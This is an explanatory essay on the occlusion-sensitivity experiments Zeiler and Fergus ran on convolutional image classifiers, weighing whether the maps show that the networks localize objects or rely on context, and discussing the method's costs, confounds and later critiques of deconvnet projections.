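# Occlusion sensitivity experiments and whether convolutional networks localize objects

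## The question of object or context, and the tools available in 2013

Occlusion sensitivity is a method for finding which parts of an image affect a classifier's output. The experimenter covers one part of the image with a patch, runs the classifier again, records how much the output changed, then moves the patch and repeats. Plotting the change against the position of the patch gives an occlusion map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and concluded that their classifier was locating the objects and not just using the surroundings.

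Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, both at New York University, used a convolutional network, or convnet, as their classifier. A convnet is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across an image, layer by layer. Convnets had been around since about 1990, but interest in them surged after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and his colleagues entered one in a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The true label was missing from its five best guesses for 16.4% of images, against 26.1% for the runner-up. It was much less clear why the convnet did so well, and Zeiler and Fergus were trying to find out.

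### From pixels to class probabilities

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. A large sum means the spot resembles the filter's pattern. Repeating this across the image gives a new grid, called the filter's feature map. The network of Zeiler and Fergus took 224 by 224 pixel images and moved 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, over them in steps of two pixels.

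Rectification then replaces every negative number in a feature map with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, here 3 by 3, which shrinks the map and discards the exact position of that value. Some layers also normalize contrast across the maps. The next layer applies its filters to these shrunken maps instead of to pixels, so its filters respond to combinations of what the layer below picked up. Zeiler and Fergus, whose network had five such layers, found corners and colour edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses in layer 5.

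After the fifth layer the network has 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers. Two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below, mix these together, and a last layer produces one score S(c) for each class c. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(k), with the sum running over all classes k.

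In any experiment that measures a class probability, P("dog") can fall even though the score for "dog" has not changed, because the score for another class went up.

The receptive field of a value inside the network is the region of the image that can influence it, and it grows with every layer. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, calculated that in a network of Krizhevsky's design it is 19 pixels across after the first pooling step and 195 after the last. They also covered small patches of the image, recorded how the value changed, and found that the region with a noticeable effect was about 70 pixels across for the last pooling step. At either size, a strong value at the dog's position in a top-layer map may come partly from the grass around the dog. The fully connected layers then combine the values from all positions, and the network outputs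 class probabilities without coordinates.

### What one label per image leaves open

Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on the 2012 ImageNet dataset, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The training loss was the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus did this in batches of 128 images for 70 passes through the data, which took about twelve days on one graphics card. The program received only a class label with each photograph, not the position of any object.

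So training strengthens whatever predicts the label, wherever it lies in the picture. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) gives the example of boats, whose photographs nearly always show water. If few other photographs in the collection show water, a filter that responds to it lowers the loss for "boat" much as a filter for hulls does. The error rate on test photographs won't reveal this, because the test boats are on water too. The paper's remedy is to include many photographs of rivers, lakes and seas without boats, so that water alone no longer predicts the label well.

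In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the nine image patches that most strongly activated one layer-5 feature map seemed to have little in common. Their visualizations suggested that the map was responding to grass in the background. So convnets do compute background features, but we can't tell from the error rate whether the probability of a class depends on them.

There was already good reason to worry about older classifiers, which used hand-designed features. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a photograph came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. They also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. The classifiers' average precision, which measures how well they rank photographs with cars above those without, averaged 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5%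 on the others.

Context may explain only part of that drop, because the objects themselves also differ between collections. When Torralba and Efros gave a classifier only the cars cropped from their photographs, it could still tell five collections apart 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, because one collection preferred side views and another was full of racing cars. They also tested car detectors against non-cars from all the collections instead of only their own. Three of the six detectors got worse by 16 to 20%, while the one trained on ImageNet lost nothing, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of ImageNet's negative examples. This is only mildly reassuring about a convnet trained on ImageNet, since a detector judges one window at a time and each window contains little of the scene.

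In *What is the Spatial Extent of an Object?*, Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha measured how much an object's surroundings could add to recognition, using the rough boxes that annotators had drawn around objects in the Pascal 2007 photographs. An earlier study of only four classes had found context superfluous, but they reported that this result did not carry over to the larger set.

The method most similar to the grey-square test was published a year earlier, in Liu and Wang's *What Has My Classifier Learned?* (2012). They studied bag-of-features classifiers, which describe an image by counting the kinds of small patches it contains. For a given image, they searched for a set of small, non-overlapping regions such that removing any one of them makes the classifier get the image wrong. A region outside the object exposed a bias in the image collection. Users could then make the classifier ignore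 inappropriate regions, and it generalized better. This improvement is good evidence that at least some of the regions were causes of the classifier's decisions.

### Two backward-pass pictures

In 2013, researchers had two new ways to visualize what in an image mattered to a convnet, and both ran the network in reverse.

Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet projection shows what activated a single feature. The user runs an image through the network, picks one activation, and sets all the others in its layer to zero. The remaining value is then projected back down through the layers, in three steps per layer. Unpooling puts each value back where max pooling found its maximum, a position the network recorded on the way up. Rectification sets negative values to zero. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to spread each value over the pattern that would have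 produced it. The result is a picture in pixels that looks like a small piece of the original image, with the parts that contributed most standing out. It covers only one activation, not the joint activity of the layer. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this limitation when they published the work at a conference in 2014.

The gradient map starts from the class score instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) first considers a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, where the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A convnet's score is not a weighted sum overall, but close to a given image I₀ it can be approximated by S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to the image, taken at I₀. Backpropagation computes w in a single pass. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and the map keeps the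 largest in absolute value. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. Because the approximation is good only for small changes, the map does not necessarily show how the score would change if the pixel, or the whole dog, were removed.

Simonyan and colleagues also showed that the deconvnet and backpropagation perform nearly the same calculation. Both use recorded pooling positions and flipped filters, but they handle rectification differently. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the feature was inactive on the way up, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the signal coming down is negative, whether or not the feature was active. Zeiler and Fergus mention in the 2014 version that they also tried the blocking rule from the upward pass, and that the pictures were significantly less clear. Clarity is a judgement about how the pictures look, and a clear picture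 can still misrepresent what drives the network. Testing that requires changing the image and observing how the network responds.

### Removing parts of the input before 2013

Neuroscientists had faced the same problem with living cells. In *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, Tanaka (1996) describes how his group studied cells in a high-level visual area of anaesthetized monkeys. They showed a cell many model animals and plants until one made it fire strongly, then simplified the image step by step while recording the cell. The simplest image that still produced the full response was the cell's "critical feature". For one cell that responded to a water bottle, this was an upright ellipse with a projection pointing down.

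Another of Tanaka's cells responded to a model pear. Its critical feature was a rounded head joined to a rounded body by a smooth, concave neck. Neither the head nor the body alone produced a response, and straightening the neck or giving it sharp corners cut the response by about 80%. An experimenter who hid only the head would see the activity vanish and might wrongly conclude that the cell was a head detector.

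The psychologist Irving Biederman tested how well people recognize line drawings with parts removed. In one experiment (Biederman, 1987), 48 people named drawings of 36 common objects after seeing each for a tenth of a second. Some drawings were complete and others had only their largest parts. People were still almost 90% accurate when they saw three or four parts of an object that needed six or nine to look complete. But when he deleted contour in places that kept viewers from working out the parts, they could not identify the object at all. The location of the deletions can matter even when the amount is the same. *Identification of everyday objects on the basis of fragmented outline versions* describes an unpublished 1985 study in which Biederman and a colleague deleted 65% of the contour in drawings, either at the corners or in the middle of the lines. People made more errors when the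 corners were missing.

Both lines of work influenced later research on convnets. Zhou and colleagues cite Biederman and Tanaka as the inspiration for a procedure that removes segments from a photograph one at a time. Each step removes the segment whose loss lowers the correct class score least, and the procedure stops when the network misclassifies the scene.

Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, turned the idea into a general method for mapping which parts of an image people use. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) describe the procedure in detail in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*. A mid-grey mask covers a photograph of a face except for some soft-edged round windows, the bubbles, at random positions. The viewer answers a question about the face, and the program adjusts the number of bubbles so that the viewer is right 75% of the time. After hundreds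 of trials, the experimenter divides the number of times each spot was visible on a correct trial by the number of times it was visible at all. If every spot mattered equally, this ratio would be 0.75 everywhere, so spots with ratios well above 0.75 are those that helped the viewer answer correctly.

Forty-five students did this with the same ten faces, in three groups with different questions. For fine detail, those naming the person relied on the eyes, mouth and chin, those judging whether the face had an expression relied on the mouth, and those judging its sex relied on one eye. So a map of this kind depends on the task as much as on the image. Bubbles shows which fragments are enough for a correct answer when most of the image is hidden, whereas a sliding patch shows how hiding one part affects the classifier when the rest is visible. The two methods can give different results. For example,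 covering one of a dog's two visible eyes may not change the answer, even if one eye would have been enough.

In machine learning, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a version in 2008 for any model that makes predictions from a list of features. To explain a single prediction, they take the model's output for that case and subtract its average output when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The difference is that feature's contribution. A grey square replaces the hidden pixels with one arbitrary value, so the result may depend on the shade of grey. Averaging over many replacements comes closer to not knowing the feature.

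### Three meanings of localization

"Localization" can mean at least three things when people apply the word to a classifier:

1. The output depends on the object's region: change the pixels there and the probability of the class changes.
2. The peak of a map, such as an occlusion map or a gradient map, lies on the object.
3. The map yields a box or a mask around the whole object.

A network's output can depend on an object's region without the occlusion map showing the object's location or outline. If hiding a boat lowers the probability of "boat" by 0.2 and hiding the water lowers it by 0.5, the output depends on the boat's region, but the map peaks on the water. The peak may also be on a dog's face while the rest of the dog barely shows up, in which case the map locates the dog but shows little of its outline.

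Simonyan and colleagues faced this last problem when they entered their gradient maps in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, which required bounding boxes. Because a map might highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they added a segmentation step. It took the object's colours from the brightest 5% of pixels in the map and the background's from the dimmest 30%, then used both to mark out the whole object. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used object positions in training. That is respectable for a network trained without boxes, but the colour segmentation contributed to the result, so the score doesn't measure only what the network had learned about position.

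Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". Their reason was that the probability of the correct class drops significantly when the square covers the object. This drop is evidence that the output depends on the object's region.

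## The grey-square test on the classifier's output

Zeiler and Fergus measured this drop by moving the grey square across a photograph whose correct class they knew. At each position, they ran the trained network and recorded the probability of the correct class and which class was most probable.

The network's weights stay fixed, so any change in the output comes from the changed pixels. At each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the activity of one feature map in the top convolutional layer to check their deconvnet pictures.

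The recordings give a probability map, which shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, and a label map, which shows the most probable class for each position.

### The two maps as formulas

Let x be the photograph, c its correct class and g the grey value. M(i,j) is a mask that equals 1 for the pixels under the square when the square is at position (i,j), and 0 for all others. The covered photograph is

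x(i,j) = (1 − M(i,j)) · x + M(i,j) · g

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. The probability map A and the label map L are

A(i,j) = P(c | x(i,j))

L(i,j) = the class k with the largest P(k | x(i,j))

and the drop at each position is D(i,j) = P(c | x) − A(i,j).

Zeiler and Fergus plotted A, so the important regions on their maps have low values and appear in blue. Some later tools plot the drop instead and colour the important regions red, so the colour scale is worth checking before reading an occlusion map.

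### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa, with the cat's head in the middle, its body just below, and a cushion in the lower left corner. When nothing is covered, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 and "sofa" 0.12. The grey square is a third as wide as the photograph and moves by its own width, so it has nine positions. The numbers in this example are invented.

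Probability of "cat" for each position of the square (invented):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Bottom | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

Most probable class for each position (invented):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | cat | cat | cat |
| Middle | cat | sofa | cat |
| Bottom | cat | cat | cat |

The largest drop, 0.60, occurs when the square covers the head, making "sofa" more probable than "cat". When the square covers the body, the probability of "cat" falls by 0.35, but the remaining 0.45 is still higher than the probability of any other class, so the label map doesn't change despite the large drop. In other cases, the label map can change after a tiny drop if two classes had nearly equal probabilities to begin with.

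Covering the cushion raises the probability of "cat" to 0.84. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a heatmap method of the same name, suggests that such regions may contain evidence for competing classes. Here the cushion would be evidence for "sofa".

Later versions of the test map other quantities. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives the standard algorithm with the relative drop, 1 − P(c | x(i,j)) / P(c | x), which is 0.75 for the cat's head. The algorithm adds this number to every pixel under the patch, so a pixel covered by several patches gets the sum of their results. *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), a paper on error correction in quantum computers, uses the squared change in the loss. Squaring removes the sign, so the cat's head and the cushion would both have positive values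 on such a map, although covering the head lowers the probability of "cat" and covering the cushion raises it.

### What the test costs and what it requires

The cat example takes ten runs of the network, nine with the square and one without. For an image W pixels wide and a square k pixels wide that moves s pixels at a time, the number of positions along each side is

n = ⌊(W − k) / s⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down, and the whole map takes n² runs. The surface-code paper gives the case of a 28 by 28 image and a 4 by 4 patch that moves four pixels at a time, which produces a 7 by 7 map, or 49 runs. A more typical setting for photographs, from the supplementary materials for *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes*, is a 35 by 35 patch that moves eight pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 photograph this comes to 24 × 24 = 576 runs. Fleuret (2019), in *Visualizing the processing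 in the input*, a course handout, adds that ideally there would be one position per pixel, which for the same photograph means 50,176 runs. A gradient map needs one forward pass and one backward pass.

The runs are independent, so a graphics card can process many at once. Each run returns probabilities for all 1,000 classes, so one sweep of the square is enough to draw a map for every class.

Comparing the maps of several classes can explain a mistake. MathWorks' MATLAB documentation page *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* does this for a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. GoogLeNet, a convnet from 2014, has no class for this cross. Its top three predictions were miniature poodle (0.23), toy poodle (0.17) and Tibetan terrier (0.11). The maps showed that the dog's back counted strongly towards the two poodle classes, while her mouth and ears counted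 towards the terrier. This suggests that GoogLeNet should classify a photograph showing mainly her face as a Tibetan terrier, and it did so for a second photograph, with a score of 0.57. This is only one photograph, but correctly predicting the output for a new image is stronger evidence for an occlusion map than looking plausible.

The experimenter doesn't need access to the network's internals. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put the grey square among the methods that treat the network as a black box, since it changes the input and measures the output. A deconvnet projection requires the filters and the recorded pooling positions, and a gradient map requires derivatives through every layer. To make the two maps of the classifier's output, the experimenter only has to submit images and read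 the probabilities, so the test works on classifiers of any design, including one that runs on someone else's server.

Lecture slides from Georgia Tech describe occlusion maps as "very expensive" but "faithful". A heatmap is more faithful the more it reflects what the network's output depends on, rather than what looks right to people. Calling occlusion maps faithful is fair in one respect, because every value comes from running the network, whereas a gradient map relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes. But the network ran on a photograph partly covered by a grey square, and people want to draw conclusions about the original photograph.

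### The photographs

Zeiler and Fergus published maps for three test photographs, whose correct classes were Pomeranian, car wheel and Afghan hound. Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), included a fourth, of an ambulance. For each photograph, the table gives the lowest and highest marks on the probability scale, the region that mattered most, and the classes in the label map's key.

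| Correct class | Probability scale | Most important region | Classes on the label map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | 0.1 to 0.9 | the dog's face | Pomeranian, tennis ball, keeshond, Pekinese |
| Car wheel | 0.1 to 0.7 | the wheel | car wheel, racer, cab, police van |
| Afghan hound | 0.05 to 0.25 | the dog | Afghan hound, vizsla, Australian terrier, Irish setter, Gordon setter, academic gown, mortarboard, neck brace, fur coat, ice lolly |
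| Ambulance (thesis only) | 0.1 to 0.9 | many parts of the vehicle | ambulance, fire engine |

Plotting software usually fits the scale to the data. If it did so here, the probability of "Pomeranian" was about 0.9 when the square covered something unimportant and about 0.1 when it covered the face. Bau Lab's course page *Salience Maps* describes the general pattern as very little effect in most places and a huge effect in a few.

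The photograph of the Pomeranian also shows a ball. When the square hides the dog's face but not the ball, the most probable class becomes "tennis ball", which is reasonable given what remains visible. Since the probabilities add up to one, part of the fall in the probability of "Pomeranian" could come from a rise in the score for "tennis ball". The other two classes on the label map, keeshond and Pekinese, are also long-haired breeds, so at some positions the network could still detect a dog but no longer favoured the correct breed.

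In the second photograph the object is a wheel, and the car around it is context. The classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, even though the strongest feature map in the top layer responded to text on the car. This photograph tests the context explanation better than the Pomeranian photograph, because wheels and cars nearly always appear together and a network could easily have learned to recognize one from the other. The other classes on the label map are all vehicles, so the network detected the car, but at those positions the car mostly counted as evidence for some kind of car rather than for a wheel.

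The Afghan hound image also shows people. The strongest top-layer feature map responded to their faces, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the grey square covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps, not only the strongest.

This network was never confident about the Afghan hound, since the scale stops at 0.25. The probability fell by at most about 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the Pomeranian, but that still left it at about a fifth of its original value. Five of the ten classes on the label map are dog breeds and four are things that people wear. ImageNet has hardly any classes for people, so clothing may be the closest match when a person is the clearest thing in view. The tenth class is "ice lolly", which Thoma (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, took as a sign that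 the classification needed further investigation. It may not mean much, though, because when the correct class has a probability of 0.25 or less, a small change can make another class the most probable, and the label map doesn't record the margin.

For the ambulance, Zeiler wrote that the output "depends on many parts of the vehicle", so no single part stands out as the face does for the Pomeranian. Neither the 2013 preprint nor the 2014 conference paper includes the ambulance photograph.

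### How far the maps answer the question about context

Besides stating that the network localizes objects, Zeiler and Fergus concluded in their discussion that it is "highly sensitive to local structure" and "not just using broad scene context". Covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall most of the way to zero. If that probability had come only from the surroundings, it would hardly have changed, because the surroundings were still visible. For these photographs, we can therefore reject the idea that the network used only the context, provided that the drop came from losing the object and not from adding a grey square.

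In his thesis, Zeiler asks the harder question of whether the network is "truly classifying the object alone". The maps can't show that. With the face covered, the probability of "Pomeranian" was still about 0.1, a hundred times what an even split among 1,000 classes would give. The remaining probability could come from the dog's body or from the background, and the map doesn't separate the two.

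One square can hide a whole face but only a small part of a lawn or a street. If the visible part of the lawn provides the same evidence as the hidden part, the probability won't change wherever on the lawn the square goes. A map can therefore be flat across the entire background even though the network depends on it.

The thesis says that little of the background appears in the deconvnet pictures of the upper layers, "since it is irrelevant to predicting the class". This goes further than the evidence, because Zeiler and Fergus show a top-layer feature map that responds to background grass, so the network hadn't discarded backgrounds altogether. The grass example is compatible with the three occlusion maps, since a network can compute a feature that has little influence on a particular class. But training rewards features only for helping to predict the labels, so it would be surprising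 if the grass feature influenced no class at all. An occlusion map for a photograph that strongly activated this feature would have been informative, but Zeiler and Fergus did not publish one.

The maps support the three meanings of localization to different degrees. For these photographs, they are good evidence that the output depends on the object's region. In the three published examples, the position with the greatest effect also lies on the object. The maps give much less support to the idea that occlusion yields a box or mask around the whole object. Thoma points out that the network always classified the Pomeranian correctly when its head was visible. A box around the blue region would probably contain the dog's face and leave out most of its body.

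"Localizing" may also not be the right word for what the network does. A bag-of-features classifier ignores the positions of the patches it counts. Hiding a dog's face removes the face patches from the count, so the probability of "dog" falls and the occlusion map has a dip at the face. Yet the classifier has no information about where the face was. The experimenter can locate it only because she knows where she put the square. The 2013 maps show that the network depends on something in a certain place, but it could do so without representing its location.

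### Weaknesses of the design

Three photographs are very few for a general claim about a network with 1,000 classes, and Zeiler and Fergus didn't explain how they chose them. They also didn't compute a score over a dataset, such as the share of photographs in which the most important position lies on the object. They described what they saw on each map in the captions.

The result can differ for other photographs. Fleuret ran the same kind of test on four images for his course. Hiding a labrador's head lowered the response of the correct class, and so did hiding an elephant's ears or the front or back of a car. But in the penguin image, hiding the ice lowered the response a lot, while hiding the penguin did not. If Zeiler and Fergus had published only a photograph like that, their readers would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

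*Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) describes a network that was supposed to tell whales apart by their callosities, the rough patches of skin on their heads. An occlusion map made with black squares showed that it also used water and splashes. Such cases weaken the general claim that convnets respond to the object, but they support the method. They show that the test can detect when a network relies on something other than the object, so the result for the Pomeranian was not guaranteed.

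Anyone repeating the 2013 experiment also has to guess some of the settings. Zeiler and Fergus do not state the size of the square or how far it moved at each step, and both affect the map. It is also unclear which network they used. The paper describes one whose first layer has 7 by 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, while the thesis describes one with 11 by 11 filters that move four pixels at a time. Each text presents the maps as results from the network it describes, but the label lists and probability scales for the three shared photographs are identical, which would be very unlikely with two different networks.

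The test's most serious weakness is that it had no control for the effect of the square itself. A grey square hides pixels, but it also adds a new object with four straight edges. Grün and colleagues warn that convnets are very sensitive to edges, so a plain patch might affect the output in unpredictable ways. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) gives an example from handwritten digits, where a grey square on the background might look like a 0 or part of an 8 or 9.

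A MathWorks blog post shows how large the effect can be. ResNet-50, a convnet from 2015, correctly classified a photograph of a man playing a French horn. After a grey square 71 pixels wide was added, the top label was "notebook", ImageNet's class for laptop computers, apparently because the square resembled one. It's unclear how much of the fall in the probability of "French horn" came from hiding the horn and how much from adding something that looked like a laptop.

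The rest of the occlusion map offers a partial control. If a grey square lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" wherever it was, the whole map would be blue, and most of it isn't. This rules out a uniform effect, but the effect may still depend on position. A grey square can look like a laptop in front of a person even if it wouldn't in the sky, and one on a dog's face might also resemble something in particular. To test this, the experimenter would have to hide the same region another way and check whether the probability still drops.

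## Occlusion tests on hidden features and deconvnet pictures

Zeiler and Fergus also used the grey square to check their deconvnet projections. If a projection shows the pixels that caused a feature's activation, hiding those pixels should lower the activation.

### The projection check

The check starts with the uncovered photograph. Of the 256 feature maps in layer 5, Zeiler and Fergus took the one with the strongest response and kept it for the whole sweep. For each position (i,j) of the square, they ran the network on the covered photograph and added up the map's values:

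B(i,j) = Σ F(u,v), with the sum running over all positions (u,v) in the feature map.

Plotting B, the feature's activation, for each position of the square gives an occlusion map for a single feature rather than a class. Zeiler and Fergus also projected the feature's activation on the uncovered photograph down to the pixels. If the projection correctly shows what activates the feature, B should be low when the square covers that part of the photograph.

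Because B is a sum over the whole map, it stays the same if the activity only moves within the map. It falls only if the feature as a whole becomes less active. A fall in B is also easier to interpret than a fall in a class probability, because feature activations don't have to add up to one and so don't fall just because another class's score rises.

In the photograph of the Pomeranian, the strongest feature's projection showed the dog's face, and the feature's activity fell when the square covered the face. Zeiler and Fergus reported a strong drop whenever the square covered the image region shown in the projection. They concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that this validated their other projections. In the 2014 conference version, they went slightly further and called the projections "accurate representations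 of the input pattern".

The argument is that the same procedure produces every projection, so if it gives the right answer where an experiment can check it, we can trust it elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it relies on a few checks to support many different projections. The published checks cover only three feature maps, all in layer 5 and each the one that responded most strongly to its photograph. The projections they are supposed to validate come from layers 2 to 5, and many are from maps that the pair picked at random. The pair also compared B with the projections by eye and did not score how well they agreed.

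### Strong features with little influence on the class

In the car wheel and Afghan hound images, the feature's occlusion map and the classifier's dipped in different places. The strongest features responded to the text on the car and to the people's faces, but the classifier depended on the wheel and the dog.

The strongest activation in a layer can contribute little to a class score, because its contribution also depends on its weight. Suppose the score for "car wheel" were a weighted sum of two features, one for text with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1, and one for wheels with an activation of 4 and a weight of 1.5. The text feature would contribute 1 to the score and the wheel feature 6, so hiding the text would remove the strongest activation but lower the score only from 7 to 6. These numbers are invented, and the real network has two fully connected layers between layer 5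 and the class scores, but the same thing can happen there.

So even a correct projection explains only a feature, not the classification. Someone who looked only at the strongest feature's projection for the car would have wrongly guessed that the network relied on the text to classify the image.

The feature and the class probability dropped at different positions of the grey square, so at least part of the effect is specific to what the square hides. If the square disrupted the whole network whenever it covered something eye-catching, the two should have dropped together, so the mismatch makes that artefact less likely.

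*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separated the effects of regions and features more directly, in a convnet that identifies aircraft models. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Blurring the regions where a selected feature was active reduced the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did. But suppressing the feature itself had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction, apparently because many other features drew on the same regions. Zeiler and Fergus hid regions but did not switch off features, so they could not have seen this difference with the Pomeranian, whose face mattered to both the strongest feature and the class.

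### How large a region drives a feature

How much we can learn from the projection check depends on the size of the feature's receptive field. The network's design sets a maximum, called the theoretical size. Zhou and colleagues measured the actual size using small patches.

For each feature, they searched 200,000 images for those that activated it most. They made about 5,000 copies of each one, covering a different place in each copy with an 11 by 11 pixel patch of random content. The patch moved three pixels at a time, which on a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 72 positions per side, or 5,184 in total. They recorded how much the feature's activation changed for each copy and plotted the changes as a map. The strongest activation occurs in a different place in each image, so they centred each map on that place before averaging the maps. The region with large changes is the measured receptive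 field.

They did this for two networks of the same design, one trained to classify objects from ImageNet and the other to classify scenes such as bedrooms and streets.

Width of the receptive field in pixels, from Zhou and colleagues:

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, object network | Measured, scene network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling 1 | 19 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 17.8 ± 1.6 |
| Pooling 2 | 67 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 37.4 ± 5.9 |
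| Convolution 3 | 99 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 52.1 ± 10.6 |
| Convolution 4 | 131 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 60.0 ± 13.7 |
| Pooling 5 | 195 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 72.0 ± 20.0 |

After the last pooling step, the measured receptive field covers only about a seventh of the theoretical area. The measured widths depend on how large a change must be to count. The test may also underestimate them for features that respond to something spread out, because an 11-pixel patch hides so little of it. Still, the gap is far too large to be explained by the choice of threshold alone, and it is nearly the same for both networks.

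Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explained most of the gap by counting paths. In a one-dimensional network with four layers, where each value is the sum of two neighbours in the layer below, five pixels can influence a value at the top. The outermost pixels reach it by one path each, the next two by four each, and the middle one by six. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the part that matters is a shrinking fraction of it.

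Training only partly changes this. In a network for labelling street scenes, Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after, while the theoretical field was 505. They measured influence with gradients instead of patches, so their agreement with Zhou's group isn't an artifact of occlusion.

These results support the projection check in one respect. A layer-5 feature depends mostly on a limited region around one spot, so it makes sense to ask whether a projection shows the right region. Features in vision transformers, a later design in which every part of the image can influence every other part from the first layer on, don't always depend on the region where they are most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, inspected the first 100 sparse autoencoder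 features at each layer of one such network. At layer 22, about 14% were most active somewhere other than the region that drove them. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, although spilled pills elsewhere in the picture were driving it.

Han and colleagues checked this with occlusion in reverse. They inserted patches of the original image one by one into a blank image and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned faster when they chose patches by tracing the activation back to the input than when they chose the patches where the feature was most active.

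### The right place but perhaps not the right detail

A deconvnet projection shows particular edges and textures at one position in the photograph. The grey square tests only the position. If the projection shows a face with sharp eyes, a nose and fur, and the feature's activity falls when the square hides the face, then the feature depends on something in that region. But the drop would look the same if the feature responded only to the dark nose.

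Details in a projection can come from the photograph as well as the feature, because the deconvnet uses pooling positions recorded from the photograph. According to *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), these positions and the starting activation are apparently the only information about the particular image that enters the deconvnet. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) concludes that a projection therefore does not directly show what a feature has learned.

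In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much a deconvnet picture depends on the feature it starts from. They ran a photograph through a network of Krizhevsky's design and made three pictures using the same recorded pooling positions. One started from the most active feature, another from a different feature picked at random, and the last from a random mixture of all the features. If a deconvnet picture shows what a particular feature responds to, the three should have looked quite different, but they barely differed, especially when they started from the deepest layers.

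The pooling positions can have this effect because they trace the contours of the photograph. Where a strong edge runs through a pooling window, the maximum tends to lie on the edge, and the deconvnet puts its values in those same places. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a property of the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. If you randomize the strength of every wave but keep its alignment, the outlines of the original image are still recognizable.

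They also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from a convnet's output and some extra information from the forward pass. Reconstructions that used the pooling positions had 36% less error than those that used only a record of which features were active. The positions therefore contain a lot of information about the image.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain the same behaviour mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a network with random filters, which has learned nothing. Max pooling mostly keeps positive responses, so the deconvnet mostly adds back filters that matched the image at that spot. Suppose a patch of the image is the two numbers (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively, and their sum is (2, 0), twice the original patch.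 With enough filters, the deconvnet recovers much of the image in this way, whichever class or feature it started from.

Trained filters aren't random, so the theory applies to them less exactly. But when Nie and colleagues tested it on a trained network and a photograph of a tabby cat, the deconvnet pictures for different classes were almost the same, while the gradient maps differed a lot.

Even the agreement about location is partly built into the design. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that a layer-5 projection looks localized mainly because the feature's receptive field is limited, not because of the photograph's content. The projection fades towards the edges of the field even when the filters are random. A feature's sensitivity to hidden pixels also fades towards the edges, for the reason Luo's group gives. An untrained network might therefore pass a rough version of the projection check.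 Zeiler and Fergus didn't test one, though it would have been a useful control.

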